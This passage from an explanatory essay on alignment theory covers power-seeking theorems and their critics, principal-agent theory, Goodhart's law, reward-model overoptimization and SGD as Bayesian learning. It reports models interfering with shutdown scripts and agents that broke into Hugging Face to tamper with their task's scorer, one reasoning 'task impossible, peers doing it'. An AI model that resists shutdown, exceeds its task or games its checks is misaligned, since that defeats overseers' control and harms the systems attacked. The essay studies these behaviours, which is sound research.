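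The proof swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent collects the shutdown reward once and the other reward repeatedly. Suppose γ is 0.9 and carrying on earns a reward of 1 on every step, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent shuts down. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and carrying on is worth 200, so the agent carries on. If shutting down was originally worth only 5, the agent carries on both before and after the swap. The goals that lead the agent to carry on therefore outnumber those that lead it to shut down. This advantage depends on the agent valuing later rewards. At γ = 0 it cares only about its next reward, so it shuts down under one goal in each pair and carries on under the other.

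Several premises replace the original ones:

- The agent has learned a goal, and acts on it competently in the new situation.
- The exchange leaves all the training rewards unchanged.
- The discount factor is high enough.
- Training is roughly as likely to produce one of the compatible goals as another, if "most goals" is to mean "probably".

The second premise fails if developers include the relevant shutdown situation in training, because the exchange would then change a reward that the agent had received. No training set includes every future situation, but a network that learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations would probably generalize to the next one. The exchange doesn't account for this because it treats the new shutdown state as unrelated to the old ones. The last premise is a counting argument over what training might find, and it has the same weakness as counting arguments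 over networks in general.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues, without relying on equal counting, that training could itself reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. An agent with such a goal would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high reward it received would strengthen the goal. If that is right, developers' good intentions in choosing rewards would not help much. But the argument applies only if the agent already has broad, misaligned goals and understands its supervisors well enough to plan around them, so it explains how power-seeking could persist through training better than how it would begin.

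### From staying on to taking over

The philosopher David Thorstad has written the most detailed criticism of these results. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raised five challenges, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops the case further. He begins by distinguishing the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

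The theorem about optimal policies mostly concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that already wanted to take over, but it doesn't show that an agent would want to take over. Thorstad also points out that the theorem defines power as the ability to achieve one's own goals, so an agent could seek it to save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they label this a conjecture and say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

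Thorstad's best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with four end states, replacing A with ten such states gives 13 end states, ten of them on the left. If each end state is counted equally, going left is now best in 10/13 of cases, or 77 percent. If the counting argument is sound, developers could make agents safe by giving them a varied enough dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would value all the sheep about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents would choose.

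A defender could reply that outcomes should count as separate only if they differ in ways the agent cares about, and that most goals people would give an AI concern the outside world, where a running system can change more things than a system that is off. This seems right, and it explains why Dreamland sounds silly. But it replaces the theorem's equal counting with a claim about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and that claim requires separate evidence.

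Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent by permuting its rewards, because the agent acts on its actual values, not the rearranged ones. Someone who built an agent that favours shutdown was "lucky" only if the rearranged values were realistic alternatives. Krakovna and Kramár's result partly answers this objection. If training leaves the value of shutdown undetermined, at least some rearranged goals are realistic alternatives, because they would have earned the same training reward. It remains an open question how many of these goals training could actually produce.

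In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants those who predict power-seeking a generous assumption, that an agent's desires are picked at random, and asks what a rational agent would then tend to do. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. A coin flip between two outcomes, for example, is never better than getting the preferred outcome for certain. He also finds biases towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom predicted, and towards choices that allow more choices later. But he thinks these biases give at most weak support to the prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would have fewer others to interact with.

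This last argument is less convincing if the agent can keep people around while controlling them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends instrumental convergence more carefully. It argues that the thesis has some truth but often predicts little, because many options can't be ranked by power. If one choice gives access to B and C and another to C and D, which is more useful depends on the goal. A choice that gives access to everything is at least as good as any other for any goal, provided it has no drawbacks. The paper therefore suggests that the thesis will be more predictive for agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the way today's chatbots handle small choices is poor evidence against the thesis, but the thesis is also hard to test safely. The argument also doesn't address Thorstad's point that an agent's values may rule out taking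 such power.

### Shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, reported in 2025 that some language models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of simple tasks. Some did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown. This looks like a plain case of instrumental convergence, since a model that is off can't finish the remaining tasks.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed the more mundane explanation that the model had been told both to complete the tasks and to accept shutdown, without being told clearly which came first. When they stated that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in their tests. Palisade then tried clearer instructions on more models and still found resistance in some of them. The rate of resistance varied with the wording, including how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival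 was at stake.

So ambiguity probably explains much of the original result but not all of it. The rest could still come from something other than a learned preference for keeping options open. Reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics rewards models for getting past obstacles, and a model might treat a shutdown script as one more obstacle.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face gives better evidence about motive, because investigators could read the agents' private reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at 100 agents that joined during the hour when most did. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, had an AI system label the reasons that each agent expressed. An agent could have several:

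| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored their task, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to understand the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents, and to find solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 percent. METR didn't check these labels in detail, and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who took part in the investigation, also reports that the most common motive was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it (Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

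Some of this fits instrumental convergence. Two thirds of the agents wanted access that would be useful for many purposes, and METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. But nearly all of them also wanted a passing score on a test, and many had a task that was impossible to complete legitimately. The theorem is about what happens across many different goals, so 100 agents with much the same goal are closer to one observation than to 100.

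Some agents also gave up their own runs to get information for the rest. This fits poorly with the idea that AI systems will value their own survival, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. If an agent's reward depended on the group's success, ending its own run could be optimal. But someone could choose a reward after the fact that makes almost any behaviour optimal, and expected utility theory has the same problem.

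The incident counts more heavily against one of Thorstad's arguments. He doubts that very capable systems would pursue badly specified goals whatever the consequences, partly because language models understand morality. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave good reasons. Many of the agents in the incident also recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely limited what they did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." However, an attack on one company's systems is very far from disempowering humanity.

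Training history could explain the agents' motives at least as well as the theorem does. If developers reward models for passing automated tests, the models may learn to seek a pass by any means that works, which would explain the agents' interest in the scorer. Anthropic's experiment with cheating on programming tasks gives this some support, since learning to cheat there led to misconduct elsewhere. But METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, so we can't use it to choose between the two explanations.

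To test whether the theorem explains how trained agents behave, researchers could keep the environment and training method fixed, train many copies of a model on different permutations of the same rewards, and see which copies avoid shutdown. In the example with four end states, the theorem predicts that 18 of 24 copies go right and the other six go left, because that is where their reward is highest. If all 24 went right, their behavior would no longer depend on their rewards, so the theorem couldn't explain it, even though the result would look like stronger evidence of power-seeking.

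## Incentive contracts and reward functions: from economics to machine learning

Employers had trouble with measurable scores long before AI developers did. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to statewide test questions to improve her own performance rating. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions her case and explains why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could pay for results.

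Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. AI researchers apply principal-agent theory by treating the developer as the principal, the AI system as the agent and the reward function as the contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom's account of how incentive contracts fail applies fairly well to trained networks, but the remedies they propose don't.

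### Two tasks and one pool of effort

Suppose a teacher divides her hours between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which nobody can measure. Her pay is

pay = fixed wage + bonus rate × measured result

The burden of the work depends only on the teacher's total hours. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week without a bonus. Each hour beyond that is more of a burden than the last. She would need about $1 to make up for the first extra hour, about $2 for the second, and so on. Children need both kinds of teaching, so let the benefit to the school be the hours she spends on basic skills multiplied by the hours she spends on creative thinking.

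On a fixed wage, the teacher doesn't mind how she splits her 40 hours, so she follows the school's wishes and spends 20 on test preparation and 20 on creative teaching. The benefit is 20 × 20, or 400. If the school pays a bonus worth $5 for each hour of test preparation, every hour she moves to it earns her $5 and takes no extra effort, so she moves them all and works about five more. The benefit is then 45 × 0, or zero. Even a bonus of one cent an hour would make her stop creative teaching entirely, and a penalty for good test results would make her stop test preparation, so the fixed wage is best.

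Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a house renovation in which the builder's courtesy and attention to detail are hard to measure. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of uncertain income.

The result is less extreme if the two tasks don't compete hour for hour. When the employer can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

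value of that hour − value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours it displaces

Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth $10, an hour of creative teaching is worth $15, and an hour of either displaces 0.4 hours of the other. The best bonus for test preparation is then $10 − 0.4 × $15 = $4 an hour. If an hour of either displaces a full hour of the other, the best bonus is −$5, so the school should discourage test preparation. If test preparation teaches basic skills that make creative teaching easier, the bonus should be more than $10.

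### Why a fixed wage doesn't help a network

This distortion requires an agent whose behaviour shifts towards whatever is rewarded more, and two tasks that compete for something limited. Reinforcement learning shifts behaviour in this way. A network doesn't get tired, but its tasks can still compete for the length of an answer, or for the number of steps that a coding agent may take before its time runs out. If the developer rewards only passing tests, training gives the agent no reason to use steps on making the code readable, and some reason to stop doing so.

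The fixed wage works because the teacher would work 40 hours anyway. A network given the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. In GRPO, which compares each answer's score with its group's average, equal scores make every difference zero, so the reward doesn't change the weights. Simpler algorithms may change them at random, but in no direction on average. A network that started with random weights would remain useless. The remedy depends on the teacher's willingness to work without a bonus, but the distortion doesn't. This difference between teachers and networks therefore blocks the inference that the remedy will work for networks, but not the inference that the distortion will occur in them.

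A language model pretrained on human text is a partial exception, since it does some useful work before any reinforcement learning. Developers can skip reinforcement learning, which is the closest equivalent to a fixed wage, but the model then misses whatever it would have learned from the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply a weaker form of the advice to AI. They suggest that designers should sometimes reward the measurable task less than they could, or not at all. For example, a self-driving car might need weaker rewards for speed so that its much less reliable rewards for cooperative driving still have an effect. This makes sense when several rewards compete, but halving a single reward does not change which policy scores best. A teacher with a small bonus is still motivated by her own interest in the work, whereas a developer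 has to build in a counterweight, for instance by penalizing departures from the original model.

### Contracts with gaps

Most of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is about why contracts and reward functions are incomplete. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, which no real contract does. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has no term covering a hurricane that destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some events, decide that others aren't worth drafting terms for, and leave out terms that no court could verify.

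Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. Designers don't think of everything, engineering takes time, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward a system can learn from. OpenAI once rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it circled to collect points from targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that such errors are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for a reward function that is wrong in places.

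They also point out a seemingly critical difference between employees and AI systems. An employee has interests of her own, while an AI system has only the goal its designer gives it, so it shouldn't need an incentive to cooperate. They answer that once the stated reward differs from what the designer wants, the two are in conflict anyway, and each does well at the other's expense. This assumes that a trained system pursues the reward it was trained on. The agent that ran past the coin didn't, and contract theory is of little help in understanding such agents.

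Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's best example is a robot that moves boxes across a room. If its reward covers only boxes, it will knock over a vase that stands in its way. A person whose contract covered only boxes would walk around the vase, because she understands the contract to include terms that nobody wrote down. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. They conjecture that alignment will require systems that can consult norms outside their reward functions in a similar way.

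The person in this example knows the norm and also has a reason to respect it. Language models now know that people object to broken vases. But many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on. Contract theory would predict roughly this behavior from an agent that knows a norm but faces no penalty for violating it.

### What economists' models leave out

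Robin Hanson has used the same literature to argue for optimism. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he criticized a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue flawed proxies and some come to seek influence, until people lose control. Hanson argued that this fear doesn't fit what economists know about agency failures. Employers do lose something to agents they can't monitor, but he saw no sign that the losses become catastrophic as agents get more capable.

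*What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) examined whether the literature supports this. Economists call what an agent gains from imperfect monitoring an agency rent. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. In that scenario, AI systems could use these rents to build up wealth and influence, and the worst harm would come after they had stopped doing the job that earned the rents. Models of delegation estimate the size of a rent but don't cover what the agent does with it.

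The literature is even less informative about accidents in which an AI does something disastrous that nobody had foreseen. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out such accidents. Carlier and Davidson also searched for models in which the agent reasons better than the principal, and found two papers after asking several specialists. Most models assume that someone can enforce the contract. The models' conclusions also change easily with the details, so extending them to a new kind of agent is risky.

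One commenter objected that real employers are also unaware of much that their agents could do, and that economists would have had good reason to replace models that ignore this if those models were badly wrong about real firms. This is a fair defence of the models as descriptions of firms, but it rests on experience with agents of roughly human ability, so it can't show that losses stay small when the agent is far more capable. Carlier and Davidson thought it would be useful for economists to study how much rent AI agents would extract, which depends on things like competition between agents and how hard they are to monitor.

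*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies principal-agent vocabulary to groups of language-model agents that delegate work to one another. It argues that economics already has definitions for recent terms about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. Definitions transfer easily because they don't depend on what the agents are like, but the theorems that use them often depend on it, as the fixed-wage example shows.

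### An analogy with its criteria written down

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, argue in the opposite direction, from machine learning to economics. They are unusually explicit about their method, using Hesse's horizontal and vertical relations and Keynes's positive and negative analogies, and judging their argument by eight guidelines from Bartha. For example, ignorance of the two domains weakens an analogy, and a modest conclusion makes it easier to defend.

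One paper draws an analogy between AI and the regulation of companies. Deep learning, which learns from examples, has succeeded over older AI programs that followed handwritten rules. The paper infers that companies might behave better under broad principles, which people interpret case by case, than under detailed rules. It calls the argument strong because both systems optimize something under constraints, both face an alignment problem, and the conclusion doesn't specify what the principles should be.

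However, they say that they haven't listed any differences, though one of their guidelines is that differences weaken an analogy. Bartha's test would first require an explanation of why learning from examples worked better. LaCroix and Bengio's explanation is that the set of rules needed to reproduce a deep network can grow exponentially with its number of layers, so a short list won't be enough. Companies plausibly face a similar problem, since good conduct is also hard to reduce to a short list of rules.

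The comparison leaves out that a company can employ lawyers to look for gaps in its instructions, whereas a translation program faces no such opponent. The closest match to the company in machine learning is a system that optimizes against a reward model, a network that has learned from examples to predict which answers people prefer. A reward model is a highly implicit standard, but experiments show that optimizers exploit it too. This suggests that implicit standards describe good behaviour better than they withstand optimization.

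### The distortion without an employee

A theorem about AI systems themselves avoids much of the difficulty of drawing analogies from employees. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a world with limited resources and several attributes that people care about. A system optimizes a proxy that includes only some of those attributes.

Their example is a program that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With starting values chosen here for illustration, optimization goes like this:

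| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The program helps at first because it moves resources from attributes that have plenty to attributes that have little. But it continues past the best point, and the users end up worse off than they were at the start.

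The theorem gives conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. True value and resource use must both increase continuously with every attribute. The proxy must stay fixed, omit at least one attribute and increase with those it includes. The system must maximize the proxy, or increase it without limit if it has no maximum. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

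The remaining condition is that, for any level of value, the possible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad. Under these conditions, optimizing the proxy eventually brings value to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

Two attributes are enough to show what the last two conditions do. Let x + y be at most 2, let the proxy be x alone, and let the true value be

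2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y)

so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. At x = 1 and y = 1, the value is about 1.26. If y can't fall below −1, the system ends at x = 3 and y = −1, where the value is about −0.8. If y can fall to −5, it ends at x = 7 and a value of about −146. But if the true value is simply x + y, the system can trade y for x forever and the value stays at 2. The states worth at least 2 then stretch out endlessly along a line, so the condition about bounded sets fails.

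This theorem doesn't require anyone to be paid, so it applies directly to any system that meets its conditions. The hardest condition to meet is full optimization. A trained network usually stops well short of the highest possible proxy score, and in the table, stopping midway gives the best result. The theorem therefore describes the end result of optimization that continues without interruption.

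Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest remedies that don't depend on anyone's willingness to work for nothing. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody can list them. Another is to keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. They prove that this helps if the system wastes no resources and moves slowly compared with the people correcting it. They add that the system must not obstruct those corrections. If it might destroy resources for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

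*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring information. It considers an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected score under a fixed objective that scores outcomes. With such an agent, under the paper's conditions, a designer could avoid catastrophe only by conveying an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Incompetent agents are harmless in this model (for example, a humanoid robot with random weights falls over), and an agent with suitably limited abilities does some good.

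They say their results apply to any objective that comes out of current industrial AI development. This may be true of the objectives, but the theorem also requires an agent that maximizes its objective exactly. Training a network on an objective doesn't guarantee that the network will do this, as the debate over power-seeking theorems showed.

### Goodhart's law

Researchers often discuss these failures under the name of Goodhart's law, whose popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Central banks had found statistical relations between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and hoped to steer the economy by controlling the quantity of money. Goodhart observed that such relations tend to break down when a government relies on them for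 control. One reason is that banks and their customers can shift business into forms the official measure doesn't count.

The law covers several different processes. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four in 2018. The school examples here are illustrations:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly error | The best student on one test was partly lucky |
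| Extremal | A relation that holds for ordinary scores fails at extreme ones | Some practice tests help, but 40 hours of them a week don't |
| Causal | The measure goes with the goal but doesn't bring it about | Good readers own many books, but giving out books may not produce good readers |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure for their own ends | A teacher passes on the answers |

Goodhart's banks were reacting to a policy, so a network with no interests of its own may seem a poor match for them. But the regressional variant doesn't need anyone to react. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. An answer that scores above average on the proxy will then, on average, be better than average in truth by only a fraction of the difference:

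true advantage = proxy advantage × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points higher on the proxy is about 2 points better in true quality on average. This is a theorem about selection, so it applies as directly to a school choosing students as to a program choosing answers. It predicts that true quality will rise less than the proxy score, but not that it will fall. If true quality falls as the proxy rises, there must also be another cause.

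### Two optimizers and one proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a fall. Human judgments are expensive, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy in two ways.

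In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't change the model's weights.

To compare the results, Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved from the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer with probability q and the optimized one gives it with probability p, then

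KL = sum over all answers of p × log(p/q)

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. Suppose the original model answers yes or no with equal probability and the optimized one answers yes 90 percent of the time. The KL divergence is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

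With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n sampling followed

d(α − βd)

and under reinforcement learning it followed

d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so it made a real prediction. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

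Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a score of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

with a score of β times that distance. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

Some invented constants show the difference. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and α = 0.46 and β = 0.15 for reinforcement learning:

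| KL divergence | True score, best-of-n | True score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| 64 | out of reach | 1.18 |

Best-of-n sampling peaks at a KL divergence of 4, where reinforcement learning can still improve a lot. By 16, best-of-n sampling has lost its whole gain, and it can't reach 64 in practice because that would take more than 10²⁸ answers per question. A developer who learned from best-of-n experiments to stop at 4 would stop reinforcement learning much too early.

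These curves make it hard to treat "optimization pressure" as a single quantity common to all optimizers, as people often do, even for two methods working on the same proxy and the same language model. Gao and colleagues explain that a change in behaviour unrelated to the reward still adds to the KL divergence, while a tiny, well-aimed change can matter a lot and add very little. Evolution strategies showed the same problem with distance between weights, since most of the distance the weights moved had no bearing on the task. The two methods look more alike when compared by proxy score, but reinforcement learning still reaches a higher peak.

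If best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need different curves, there is little reason to expect a curve from either to describe companies or natural selection. The reinforcement-learning formula has extended better to closely related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments are used as a proxy for true quality. The formula's errors were half as large as those of a quadratic curve. This is some evidence that the curve's shape doesn't depend on having an explicit reward model, though the formula alone could not have shown this.

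### A ceiling set by the data

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data led to better true scores, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of possible answers as draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers and a KL budget of K. They prove that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

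σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

The part with K limits how far a model can shift towards rare, excellent answers without departing from its original behaviour. The part with M reflects the fact that M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The developer knows nothing about the other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. Choosing among the compared answers gains a limited amount, because the best of N draws from a bell curve is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

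More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand relevant to each question, the data ceiling is about 3.6σ. Twice as many comparisons raise it to about 3.8σ. Doubling the ceiling would take about 65 trillion comparisons. Once the KL budget exceeds the logarithm, a bigger budget doesn't raise the ceiling, and Aouad and colleagues warn that it risks over-optimizing the proxy.

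Tests of the relation treated a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the truth and used models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as proxies. The relation accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance. The tests used best-of-n sampling and policy tilting, which gives more probability to answers with higher proxy scores. The paper also cites work from 2023 to 2025 in which cautious scoring, or combining several reward models, reduced the damage from over-optimization.

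The ceiling is easier to transfer than Gao and colleagues' curves because its proof assumes nothing about how the optimizer works. It applies to any method with the same data and KL budget, if the assumptions about answers and comparisons hold. But it is less specific than the curves, because it doesn't predict how close a method will get to it or whether true quality will fall if optimization continues.

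### When rare errors are enormous

Extreme values are very rare under a bell curve, so a small KL budget allows only a small gain. Heavy-tailed errors produce enormous values much more often, though still rarely. In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed that with such errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. They called this result "catastrophic Goodhart".

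Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than x points with probability 1/x². One answer in a trillion is then overrated by more than a million points. If a model starts giving such an answer one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.02, because 999 answers in 1,000 come from the original distribution. If the errors are unrelated to true quality, the model's usefulness hasn't changed. Under a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the same KL divergence could raise the average proxy score by at most 0.2.

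A penalty on KL divergence, the usual protection against over-optimization, can't prevent this because the penalty would be almost zero. However, the result is about which models would score well, and it doesn't show that training would find them. Reinforcement learning starting from the original model would have to sample a one-in-a-trillion answer before it could reinforce it, unless milder errors led there step by step.

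The reward models that Kwa and his colleagues measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but other kinds of reward may not. When a program scores code by whether it passes its tests, the score has a maximum, which limits how much the program can overrate an answer. A reward based on the money an agent makes has no such limit. A KL penalty that worked well with a reward model could therefore fail when the same developer uses the same algorithm to train an agent to make profits.

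## Bayesian learning theory and networks trained by gradient descent

Researchers have tested whether results about an ideal Bayesian learner also hold for networks trained by gradient descent. They did this by training a small network up to a million times and counting how often each outcome occurred, which is impossible with human evolution. The question matters for safety because some arguments that training will produce misaligned AI systems assume that the results do hold.

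### A distribution and a path

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one list of weights for a network. Every possible list is a hypothesis, and the prior is often a bell curve around zero for each weight. Updating on the data gives the posterior:

posterior probability of w ∝ prior probability of w × e^(−nL)

Here w is the list of weights, n is the number of data points, L is the network's average loss on them, and e^(−nL) is the probability the network assigns to the data. If two networks have the same prior probability and losses of 0.50 and 0.51, the first is 2.7 times as probable as the second after 100 data points and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000.

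SGD starts from one random set of weights and follows one path toward lower loss. Runs from many starting points produce a distribution of end points, but that distribution depends on the paths SGD takes to reach them. Nearly all of these paths can miss a region of weight space that holds most of the posterior probability.

Extra noise can bring SGD closer to Bayesian learning. *MCMC* (2025) explains that SGD looks for a single point with low loss, while a related method called Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step in order to sample from the posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), plain SGD would also sample from the posterior if its own noise had the right strength and was the same everywhere and in every direction. This condition fails badly in the network with two weights whose gradients all lay on one line.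 *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves to an optimum and then bounces around near it. With suitable settings, the points it visits there approximate samples from the posterior. But this result only covers the area around one optimum, and for safety it usually matters more which of several distant solutions training will reach.

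### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared how often SGD reaches a function with that function's Bayesian posterior probability. They trained a network with two hidden layers to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, stopping each run once the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images, and counted each of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sets of answers as a different function. They estimated how often SGD reached each function from a million runs. To estimate the posterior probabilities, they drew a million samples from an approximation to the posterior that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks.

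The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. The average error on the new images was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the posterior. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement for other kinds of network, for pictures of clothing and film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. They conclude that networks generalize well mainly because random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and that SGD contributes much less.

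The agreement broke down when 20 percent of the training images had random labels. The functions common to both samples still accounted for 99.3 percent of the posterior probability, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs ended at one of them. The trained networks also made more errors, 13.4 percent against 5.8 percent.

Mingard and colleagues have a plausible explanation. If one function occupies vastly more of the weight space than the alternatives, almost any search will probably find it. They point to a similar effect in evolution, where a lineage reaches RNA shapes roughly in proportion to how often random genotypes produce them. This explanation could become a universality argument, since it doesn't depend on how the search works, but it requires very large differences in volume between functions. With noisy labels the differences are smaller, and the details of the search start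 to affect which function is found.

The test also counts two networks as the same function if they agree on 100 images of digits, even if they would behave very differently on other inputs.

### Trading loss against complexity

Mingard and colleagues compared only functions that fit the training data perfectly. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also covers solutions that fit less well. Its central quantity is the free energy of a region of the weight space, which is minus the logarithm of the region's total posterior weight before rescaling. A region with lower free energy is more probable. For large n,

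free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss of the best network in the region, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures that network's complexity.

λ measures how quickly the range of good weights shrinks as n grows, where a network counts as good if its loss is within 1/n of the best. If the loss depends on a single weight as w², the good values lie within 1/√n of zero. This range shrinks as n to the power −1/2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range shrinks only as n to the power −1/4, so λ is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that must be set precisely in a solution.

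Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and a λ that is higher by 2. With n data points, the lower loss raises the complex solution's log probability relative to the simple one's by 0.01n, and the higher λ reduces it by 2 log n. These effects cancel when n/log n is 200, at about 1,460 data points. With 500 data points, the simple solution is about 1,700 times as probable as the complex one, but with 3,000, the complex one is over a million times as probable.

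The approximation leaves out smaller terms, such as the difference in prior probability between the two regions. If those terms favour the simple solution by 3 units, the crossing moves to about 1,800 data points.

### A pentagon that training didn't leave

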